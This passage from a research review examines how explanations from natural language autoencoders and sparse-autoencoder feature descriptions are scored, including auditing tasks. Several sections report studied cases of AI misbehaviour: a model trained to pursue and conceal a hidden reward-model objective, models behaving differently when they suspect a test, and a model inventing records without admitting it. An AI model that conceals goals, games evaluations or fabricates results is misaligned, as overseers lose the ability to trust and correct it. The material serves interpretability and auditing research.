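| Author's age | 901 blog posts | 10–19, 20–29, 30 or over |
| Historical period | 996 excerpts from books | 1700–1780, 1780–1860, 1860–1920 |
| Author's native language | 849 essays in English | nine, including Japanese, Urdu and English |

They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Then they asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 different wordings, once with the text and once with only an NLA's explanations of four to eight activations from that text. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the text. The same model read both, so the difference can't come from one reader knowing more than the other.

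Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge, meaning information that the model encodes but can't or won't output. That is the most natural reading, but the verbalizer may also add inferences of its own. For example, the activation might encode homework and exams, and the verbalizer might infer that the author is a teenager. Either way, the clues must have come from the activations, because the verbalizer never receives the text.

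The advantage depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 is much more accurate from the text alone, so the explanations can add less. Bazzani and Mossing expect the three tests to work for models near Qwen3-8B's level and suggest finding other attributes for stronger models.

When these tests are used to compare NLAs, Opus 4.8 is the blind reader, and it must list every distinct claim about the attribute without reconciling them. If one explanation suggests a Japanese author and another a Korean one, both go on the list and the correct answer earns only partial credit. Without this rule, the reader could pick the more plausible claim and hide the NLA's inconsistency.

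Bazzani and Mossing also test whether explanations reveal the secret words of 20 Taboo models. The NLA describes one activation, from the start of the assistant's turn, and Opus gets three guesses at the word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", the ordinary NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model as a whole doesn't represent the word.

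The arithmetic test uses 4,913 competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. Qwen must answer immediately, so any working has to happen inside the model. The NLA describes the activation just before the answer, and Opus decides whether the explanation mentions a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula", which relates a polynomial's coefficients to its roots.

This judge receives the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer along with the explanation. It can recognise a method that would work, but not whether Qwen used it. A verbalizer that recovered only the type of problem could pass by naming a standard technique. The score also counts a problem as a success if any of five explanations passes, which makes lucky guesses more likely to count.

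### Better reconstruction, worse answers

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, using four versions of the training recipe and three runs of each. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that they went in different directions, although the reconstruction reward kept improving.

| Test | After round 100 | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
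| Arithmetic methods, historical period | fell | the activation has the information, but reconstruction gives little reward for it |
| Author's age | stayed flat | the activation may have little more to give |
| Secret words | rose for most of training | the reward favours the information, and the NLA was still learning to report it |

Bazzani and Mossing offer these reasons as suggestions, not results. The first is plausible because explanations are limited to 150 tokens, so including one detail can mean leaving out another. Quoting a phrase from the source text may help the reconstructor more than mentioning that the prose sounds Victorian, even if a person would find the comment about style more useful.

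In another experiment, they trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read activations from the same 12 positions. Copying the last few words is therefore enough to get most of the round-trip score, but it gives an auditor nothing that wasn't already in the transcript.

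The falling scores are more direct evidence against relying on FVE than the high rate of false claims is, because one could dismiss false details as harmless if the explanations kept getting more informative. For two of the questions, a reader learned less from explanations that reconstructed the activation better. The comparison is within each run, so differences between target models can't explain it. Someone who chose the final version of the NLA for its higher FVE would have chosen a worse one for these tasks.

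This evidence comes from a single small target model, and other tests had more favourable results. All five scores reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues improved with training. Lek and colleagues' hard-negative separation also improved, though both its parts levelled off after about 200 of 1,600 updates. FVE seems to be a reasonable guide early in training, when nearly all the measures improve together, but a poor one later.

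Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar when they trained verbalizers to answer questions, turning them into activation oracles. More reinforcement learning beforehand didn't consistently produce a better oracle, and sometimes the best one came from a verbalizer that had only been through the supervised phase. Lek and colleagues used the average score with the blind reader, rather than FVE, to choose which late version of each NLA to report.

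### Searching for a keyword

When the answer is a single word, a researcher can search for it without a judge model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, define two hit rates. They generate K explanations of each activation, usually four, and calculate

HR = (explanations that contain the word) / (all explanations)

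HR_any = (activations with the word in at least one of their K explanations) / (all activations)

Suppose there are two activations with four explanations each, and the secret word appears in one of the eight explanations. HR is 1/8, or 12.5%, and HR_any is 1/2, or 50%. HR suits an auditor who reads one explanation per activation, and HR_any suits one who reads all four. An auditor would also have to recognise the secret word among the other words, which neither figure measures.

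The first experiment tested arithmetic on activations. Older research on word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives something close to "queen". Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations in the same way and gave the result to Anthropic's released NLAs. When the activations came from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of explanations contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted one.

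They then applied the same idea to Taboo models, running the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same neutral prompt, subtracting one activation from the other, and having the NLA describe the difference. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models. Hit rates were highest at tokens before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes, so the word can't have come from the prompt.

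As a control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often each model's explanations contained the other models' secret words. The NLAs mentioned "book" often for every model, and "song" to a lesser extent. A high hit rate for "book" is therefore weak evidence that the NLA has detected that secret. The rate is informative only when compared with the rate for models that have a different secret.

The NLAs also compared differently on hit rate than on FVE. On prompts about the Taboo game, Gemma-3-12B's NLA reconstructed the fine-tuned models' activations almost as well as the original model's, losing only 0.02 FVE on average, while Llama-3.3-70B's lost 0.31. Yet Gemma-3-12B's NLA was the worst of the four at revealing secret words. The comparison is loose, because the FVE figures are for single activations and the hit rates are for differences between them. Still, an auditor who chose between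 these two NLAs by how well they reconstructed the fine-tuned models' activations could easily have chosen the one that was worse at revealing secret words.

A keyword search misses synonyms, can match sentences that deny the word's relevance, and is hard to apply to a broad trait. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied three models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They used a language-model agent to work out what the training had changed, and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with NLA explanations of the activation differences, 3.18 with an activation oracle, and 1.80 when it could only give the models a few prompts.

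Part of the problem was how the agent read the explanations. They usually opened with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent took the repeated remarks about format as the main finding and tended to overlook the subject, which only some explanations mentioned. A keyword search for "financial" would have counted those explanations as hits.

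### Finding a hidden objective

An auditor usually starts with neither a list of possible answers nor a keyword. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this harder case with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

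The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the model, read NLA explanations, inspect sparse autoencoder components or search the training data. The agent also had the conversations, so this is not a pure blind-reader test. But the agent had to decide what to ask and which explanations to believe.

At the end of each run, the agent submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and listing odd behaviours was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They also changed an earlier set of instructions to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. That change may have helped the NLA runs, though the same rules applied to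 every set of tools.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the reply, and found a reference to "known reward model biases". The NLA had an advantage because its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model.

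The agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time, while accuracy on classification was 86%. This shows how much easier a task is when the reader knows what to look for. A classification question directs the reader to the relevant part of one explanation, but the agent had to find a few relevant phrases among many explanations, and some of the rest were presumably false.

The benefit also depended on the agent's other tools. NLAs improved the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. But when an agent could search only the part that contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents identified. They mainly helped an agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed, such as the chocolate, with reward-model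 bias.

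## How are explanations of single features scored?

An explanation of a whole activation is hard to score partly because the activation occurs only once, at one token of one text. Sparse autoencoder features are easier to study, and researchers had been scoring descriptions of them for some years before NLAs appeared.

### Features and their references

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into learned components called features. Each feature has a direction, from a large dictionary, and a weight, which shows how strongly the feature is present at a given token. Nearly all the weights are zero, and a feature "fires" when its weight is above zero.

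The same feature can fire in thousands of texts, so researchers can collect the passages where it is strongest and look for what they have in common. If a feature is strongest on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", then "city names" is a reasonable description. Neuronpedia publishes descriptions that language models wrote this way, and researchers use them as references for scoring other descriptions. A whole activation doesn't recur across texts, so nobody can write a reference for it this way.

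### Agreement with the reference

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features. The explainer receives only the feature's direction, without any example texts. It learned from Neuronpedia descriptions, and the test used 1,550 features that it had not trained on. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compares each new description with the reference and grades the match from 1 to 5. Its instructions include these examples:

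| Explainer's description | Reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| cooking recipes | financial transactions | 1 |
| dogs and cats | farm animals | 2 |
| sunny weather and rain | climate conditions | 3 |
| jazz musicians and concerts | music | 4 |
| Shakespeare's plays | works by Shakespeare | 5 |

If the judge can't decide between 4 and 5, it must choose 5. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 100, the trained explainer averaged 76.2. A baseline that copied the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and the same model without training scored 40.1, even though it got five attempts.

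Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained similar explainers for Google's Gemma 3 models but used a yes/no judge. The judge must answer yes if the two descriptions are synonyms, overlap strongly or have a strong direct association, or if one includes the other. The best explainer agreed with the reference for 52.3% of features in a test set with an ordinary quality standard and 56.1% in one with a stricter standard. Agreement reached 80.5% for features near the start of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training prioritises. The untrained model never exceeded 2.5%.

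The two studies' scores aren't comparable, since one is an average grade and the other is the share of features that pass a yes/no test. The judges also differ in how they treat descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. If an explainer writes "jazz musicians and concerts" for a feature described as "music", it loses a quarter of the marks on the graded scale but should pass the yes/no test. Writing "music" for a feature that fires only on jazz should also pass that test, so an explainer could get many yes verdicts by naming broad topics.

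Sometimes the reference is broader than the explainer's description. One Gemma feature is always strongest on the word "forever". Its reference is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the explainer's description is "forever". A yes verdict credits the explainer but doesn't show that its description was more precise than the reference.

### Errors in the references

The reference descriptions are themselves guesses by a language model. Before building their test sets, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random Gemma features by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no sufficiently clear pattern. The Neuronpedia description was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate reference.

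A Qwen language model therefore selected features with consistent examples and a specific, well-supported reference. This makes the verdicts more meaningful, but it limits the results to features that are easy to describe. The same model later judged agreement with the references it had selected, so any blind spot it has could affect both steps.

Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that their judge had given the lowest grade. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer, while 43.5% were due to poor references and 11% to mistakes by the judge. Most of the rest involved features that fire too rarely to characterise well. One feature fired on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described these as phrases that express a contrast, but the reference described them as technical terms about computation.

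They suggest that automated scores may underestimate the explainer. This is true of the lowest grades, but they didn't do the same analysis for high grades, some of which the explainer may have received for repeating mistakes it learned from Neuronpedia.

### Simulation

Simulation avoids the need for a reference by testing whether a description predicts where the feature fires. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for individual neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical procedure for features:

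1. Record the feature's strength on every token of many 64-token passages, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Give GPT-4 five of the passages where the feature is strongest, and have it write a description.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other passages, five where the feature is strong and five chosen at random. It predicts the strength on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

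The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where a is the true strength at a token, p is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose a feature fires only on stringed instruments, and the test passages are "She tuned her cello" and "He hit the drums". Its true activation is 8 on "cello" and 0 on the other seven words. The table gives invented predictions from four descriptions, with 0 for every word not listed.

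| Description | "tuned" | "cello" | "drums" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stringed instruments | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| musical instruments | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.65 |
| music | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.61 |
| drums | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.14 |

Predicting 10 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because correlation ignores the overall scale. "Musical instruments" scores about a third below the maximum, whereas a yes/no judge with "stringed instruments" as its reference should accept it. The whole loss comes from the word "drums". If the second passage were "He hit the ball", the first two descriptions would both score 1. Randomly chosen passages probably contain few near misses like "drums", so simulation can also score broad descriptions too highly.

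Simulation falls between the round-trip score and direct judging. Like the round trip, it scores an explanation by how well a model can predict activations from it. But the simulator is usually a general language model that was not trained with the explainer, so joint training cannot have produced a private code between them.

Li, Guo and colleagues used both simulation and their agreement judge, with all scores out of 100:

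| Source of the description | Agreement | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained model, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 |
| Neuronpedia reference | 100 | 43.3 |

The references predicted the features slightly less well than the trained explainer did, so an explanation could agree with them perfectly and still be imperfect. Copied descriptions scored much higher than the untrained model on agreement but slightly lower on simulation, perhaps because they have the style of a reference without fitting the particular feature. The simulator wasn't fully independent, though, since Li, Guo and colleagues had trained it on Neuronpedia descriptions too.

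### What a simulation score depends on

The correlation covers the tokens of all the passages together, so a simulator can score well by recognising which passages contain the feature, without identifying the right words. Chen (2026) tested this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using 400 neurons from OpenAI's original release. The files list the five strongest passages first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else averaged 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions.

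This shows that a score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without a baseline. It doesn't show that GPT-4 exploited the shortcut, because GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the passages. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description, and testing the simulator with descriptions of other features. On passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions helped it predict the features.

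Scores for individual features also depend heavily on which passages the researcher randomly draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. This share was about zero for both models when they drew new random passages, but 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other when they only paraphrased the descriptions. Simulation scores thus depend more on a description's meaning than on its wording, but one run is a poor guide to which features have the best descriptions.

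Testing these scores against known answers would help, but it is hard to do. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests several other measures on synthetic activations whose true features are known. Scores based on descriptions can't be tested this way because they need real text.

### Replacing part of a model with descriptions

Simulation normally scores one feature at a time. A harder test is whether descriptions of all the features can together replace part of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

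They replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 fire at a time. Llama 3 8B then predicted each feature's strength from its description and the text so far, and the rest of Pythia ran on these predictions. If the descriptions contained everything that mattered, Pythia would predict the next word about as well as with the transcoder's actual feature strengths.

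With the transcoder alone, Pythia performed only about as well as an earlier version trained on 25% of the data. With every feature simulated from its description, it performed about as well as a version trained on 10–15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero had a similar effect, so the descriptions preserved almost none of the layer's contribution. Even this result required adjusting the predictions so that each feature fired about as often and as strongly as it really does. Without the adjustment, Pythia did about as well as a model that had barely been trained.

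The main problem was false alarms. When a feature wasn't firing, the predictions were right only about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, of which only 32 really fire, that means roughly 6,500 false alarms. Even at 99%, there would be more than 300. This problem is easy to miss in ordinary scoring, which typically uses similar numbers of passages with and without the feature, so 80% seems respectable.

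EleutherAI found the same weakness in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of the firing features from their descriptions and correctly ruled out about 90% of the others, but it still wrongly marked about 13,000 features as firing when only about 50 were. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama recognised only 44%, so a stronger reader did not fix the problem. Among firing features, the correlation between predicted and true strengths was only 0.1 to 0.2.

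Requiring an explanation to replace the feature in a working model is a demanding standard. An explanation like "city names" can help a researcher understand a feature even if it fails this test. But the test exposes missing detail that comparing the explanation with a short reference would not.

### Intruder detection

A simulation score can be low because the description is poor, or because the feature fires on such a mixture of things that no short description would fit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that scores based on explanations don't separate these two causes. They also question whether an interpretable feature must be describable in a few words, since people may recognise a pattern they can't easily state.

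Intruder detection is an alternative that uses no explanation. A person or a language model receives five short passages with some words highlighted. The feature fires in four of them, and the task is to find the fifth. The four come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so the test can cover weak activations as well as the strongest. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

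Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small model and were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the feature was at its strongest. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order.

This looks more encouraging than the inspection by Meng and colleagues, who found no clear pattern in over three quarters of the Gemma features. However, the models, autoencoders and tasks all differ. Spotting the odd one out is easier than naming what the others have in common, which fits Paulo and Belrose's point about patterns that are hard to state.

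Intruder detection doesn't test whether an explanation is good, so it can only complement simulation. If people can find the intruder but a simulator fails when given the description, the problem is probably in the description or the simulator. If people can't find the intruder either, the feature itself may have no clear meaning.

### Applying these methods to whole activations

Simulation can score an explanation of a whole activation, even without a reference. Li, Guo and colleagues treated the activation as a direction and measured how closely token activations from other texts aligned with it. A simulator then predicted this alignment from the explanation. Their trained explainer scored 49.7, compared with 43.3 for the untrained model and 38.9 for copied descriptions.

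The trained explainer's score on whole activations is higher than its 45.1 on features, but this doesn't mean it explains whole activations better, because the patterns to predict are different. The test also favours explanations that describe what an activation has in common with many others. For the text about Jonn Hart, an explanation conveying "somebody's real name" could help predict which other tokens have similar activations. Getting the name Di'Jonn Grizzell right would probably add little, since hardly any other text contains it. A source-support judge is better suited to checking such details.

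Paulo and Belrose's objection also applies to explanations of whole activations. When an NLA gives the wrong name, a low score can't show whether the verbalizer misread the activation or the activation didn't contain the name. Dingeto's probes suggest that the second case is common.

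## How are claims about the model's own processing and behaviour tested?

An auditor may read in an explanation that a model suspects it is being tested, or that it ignored a tool because it had already worked out the answer. Researchers can't settle either claim from the source text, so they have compared explanations with other readouts of the model, changed the conditions under which the model runs, and altered the activations themselves. The most demanding check is whether explanations help someone predict how the model would have behaved with a different prompt, and NLAs have so far done badly on it.

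### Agreement with other tools

In one test from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the transcript, and its explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later returned to that answer instead of using the tool's.

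They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" fired across the original problem, before the tool had run. Opus's final answer drew on both the early result and the tool's 492, but more on the early result.

The graph supports the main claim well because it locates the early answer and estimates its effect on the output. But the explanations also referred to deception at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive, because the explanations didn't mention deception at earlier tokens. The graph traces where the number came from, so it can't confirm that interpretation.

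The checks were simpler for the case where Opus answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the explanations for language names. References to the language Opus later used appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. One prompt mentioned vodka, but Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne, so it wasn't reacting to the word "vodka" alone.

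Such checks can confirm a hypothesis without showing that anyone needed the NLA to think of it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with NLAs, including these two. They described each behaviour without giving its cause and asked two Claude models, trained before the NLA results appeared, for five guesses. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. For the rigged tool, their first guess was the published cause every time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. Even so, an explainer that gave the most obvious cause would have passed the same checks.

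### Changing how much a prompt looks like a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and what it writes is a poor guide to whether it has recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

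Nobody can directly check what a model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower its suspicion that it was being tested. For each transcript, the NLA explained the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A grader, which they had checked against their own judgements, marked the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations showed that the model recognised a test.

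| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts instead of real use | more awareness | above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "being tested" | more or less awareness | moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting evaluation prompts to look realistic | less awareness | equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

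On seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs. Here the vector was the difference between activations on a prompt that stated that the model was being tested and activations on a matched prompt that didn't. The researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the explanations may have mentioned tests because the NLA detected the added vector. The result is useful for showing that the NLA can read this direction, but it is weak evidence about what the model infers without steering.

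The realistic rewrites avoid this problem because they change only the prompt. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four compounds it was. But a rewrite changes how the text looks as well as whatever the model believes about it, which is the difficulty Šekrst and Geld raised.

These results show only the direction of differences between conditions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that a single explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If each explanation independently had a 0.5% chance of showing awareness, the share of flagged transcripts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of tokens sampled. That is 5% for 10 tokens, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200, with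 no change in the model. The percentages can be compared between conditions if the sampling is the same, but they have no natural meaning on their own.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Opus's responses than in the NLA's explanations. Part of the gap arises because only fifty tokens were sampled from a response several thousand tokens long. But the suspicion was missing even from the explanations of tokens right beside the place where Opus wrote it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave this for future work.

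Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer using the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. A follow-up question lets the model put together clues that it hadn't connected while responding, and it relies on the model to answer honestly. They speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it works from a single activation.

### A model that marks its own suspicions

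To calibrate any of these measures, researchers need to know whether the model recognised a test in each response. Donnelly and colleagues tried to provide that record with a model organism, a model trained to have a known property so that others can study it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents, which said that a family of models called X100 adds a section sign (§) to an answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated. Further training made the organism discuss evaluation much less often in its written reasoning while still adding the sign to its answers. It still mentioned evaluation in 11% to 20% of its responses to three sets of benchmark questions.

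The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and when the prompt also stated whether the conversation was an evaluation.

| Prompts | Nothing stated | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

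The sign clearly depends on the idea of evaluation, because a statement in the system prompt can nearly eliminate it, even from exam questions. Without such a statement, however, the organism mostly marks questions that look like an exam. Its use of the sign correlates with the base model's written remarks about test questions, but not with the base model's suspicions about why someone is making a request.

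The model organism is a poor stand-in for the cases that worry auditors most. On Agentic Misalignment, a set of tests of whether an AI agent would act against the organisation it works for, the sign appeared in 0.2% of responses, and in only 0.4% when the organism had been told it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute these low rates to the unfamiliar format, since they had trained the organism mainly on benchmark-style prompts.

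They then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. All the tools came from the base model, so none had learned what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUC of 0.661, where 0.5 is chance. The best activation oracle readout reached 0.632. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which converts an activation into scores for words, reached 0.717. These figures overstate the tools' performance, because each is the best of at least ten versions. High scores on one of the four sets also mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign there with an AUC of 0.973.

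The low scores could reflect weak tools, but they could also arise because the organism had not yet recognised the test when the researchers recorded the activation, or because it had learned to produce the sign in a way that tools built for the base model can't detect. The sign is a more reliable label than the source of a prompt, because it varies between responses and changes with what the model has been told. But Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA, so their work doesn't yet show whether NLAs measure evaluation awareness accurately.

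### Steering with an edited explanation

None of this establishes that the state an explanation describes affects what the model does. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and used the edits to steer the model. The reconstructor turns the original explanation and the edited one into two vectors, and the difference between them is Δ. The researchers then change the model's real activation h at one token:

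h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

One of these edits concerned a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". In the explanation at the end of that line, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". This switched Opus's rhyme about half the time. From α = 0.5 upwards, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. Some completions were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

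Replacing the activation's direction entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus. The same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures with Opus.

The second experiment was designed to address the objection that adding a "mouse" vector makes a model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it Opus almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the NLA's explanations, most clearly at the bracket that closed the formula's tag.

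The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of that token and averaged the resulting directions. Steering with the average made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Because the edit contained no odd number for the model to copy, the result is better evidence that the explanation had captured something upstream of the answer.

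The effect is fragile, because Opus's preference for even numbers depends on the size of the reward and details of the sampling, and it doesn't seem to appear through the public version of the model. The random vector is also a weak control, because a general "penalty" direction might discourage whatever the model was about to do, even if the activation encoded nothing about even numbers. A more convincing control would make the same change of "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation of an unrelated text.

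Every test of this kind also depends on the reconstructor. For the steering to work, the reconstructor must turn "penalty" into a direction that affects the model roughly as the English word suggests. Successful steering is therefore evidence against a private code for those words, but it doesn't prove that the original explanation was true. If an NLA had wrongly claimed that Opus was planning to write "horse", changing "horse" to "mouse" in the explanation might still have made Opus write "mouse". Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove the explanation true either, since the NLA that Zhang and Turner started on implausible statements rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one.

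### Detecting the influence of a hint

An auditor usually wants to know why a model did something, which depends partly on what the model would have done under different conditions. For example, a model that agrees with a user's false claim may be flattering the user or may be confused. It would have answered correctly without the user's opinion only if it was flattering the user.

Bazzani and Mossing built a simple version of this problem from MMLU questions. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then a final question in which the square marked a wrong one. They kept cases where Qwen got the final question wrong and asked it again without the square. If Qwen then answered correctly, they concluded that the square had influenced it, and if it gave the same wrong answer, that the square had made no difference. They required consistent answers in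 at least four of five attempts and collected 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

The text looks alike in both types of case, so an explanation that only describes the text shouldn't help to tell them apart. This makes the test much harder than the earlier one with black squares, which required only a fact about the text.

The NLA explains the activation at the last square, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. Opus also receives 48 other explanations with their correct labels. The scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training. Bazzani and Mossing tried giving the NLA activations from 28 layers, adding information from earlier tokens, and penalising false claims near the end of training. These changes improved scores on most of their other evaluations but not on this one.

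A blog post by jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, describes a similar failure in two released NLAs. Using the explanations to identify the model's answer gave an AUC of 0.992. The AUC was 0.814 for identifying which way somebody had pressed the model to answer, but only 0.601 for identifying whether that pressure had changed the answer. An auditor who read about both the pressure and the answer might easily assume that the pressure had caused the answer.

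Detecting a lie may be easier, because it doesn't require a comparison with another prompt. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that Qwen couldn't complete, such as looking up a record with a broken tool. They kept episodes in which it reliably invented the missing information and didn't admit it. The NLA described activations from the invented passage, and Opus judged whether the explanations showed that Qwen knew the information was false. A phrase like "mock license records" was typical evidence.

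This judge raised a false alarm only about 1% of the time on transcripts without an invention. But the results differed so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use the test to compare NLAs. The word "mock" could also mean either that Qwen represented the records as its own invention or that it represented the whole task as artificial.

### Predicting what an edit would change

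Hints are a narrow case, because the researcher knows in advance what might have influenced the model. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, called CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt.
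3. Opus proposes causes and tests them, usually with 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target model gives 30 new answers after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support Opus's conclusion.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead, Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 answers. The misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

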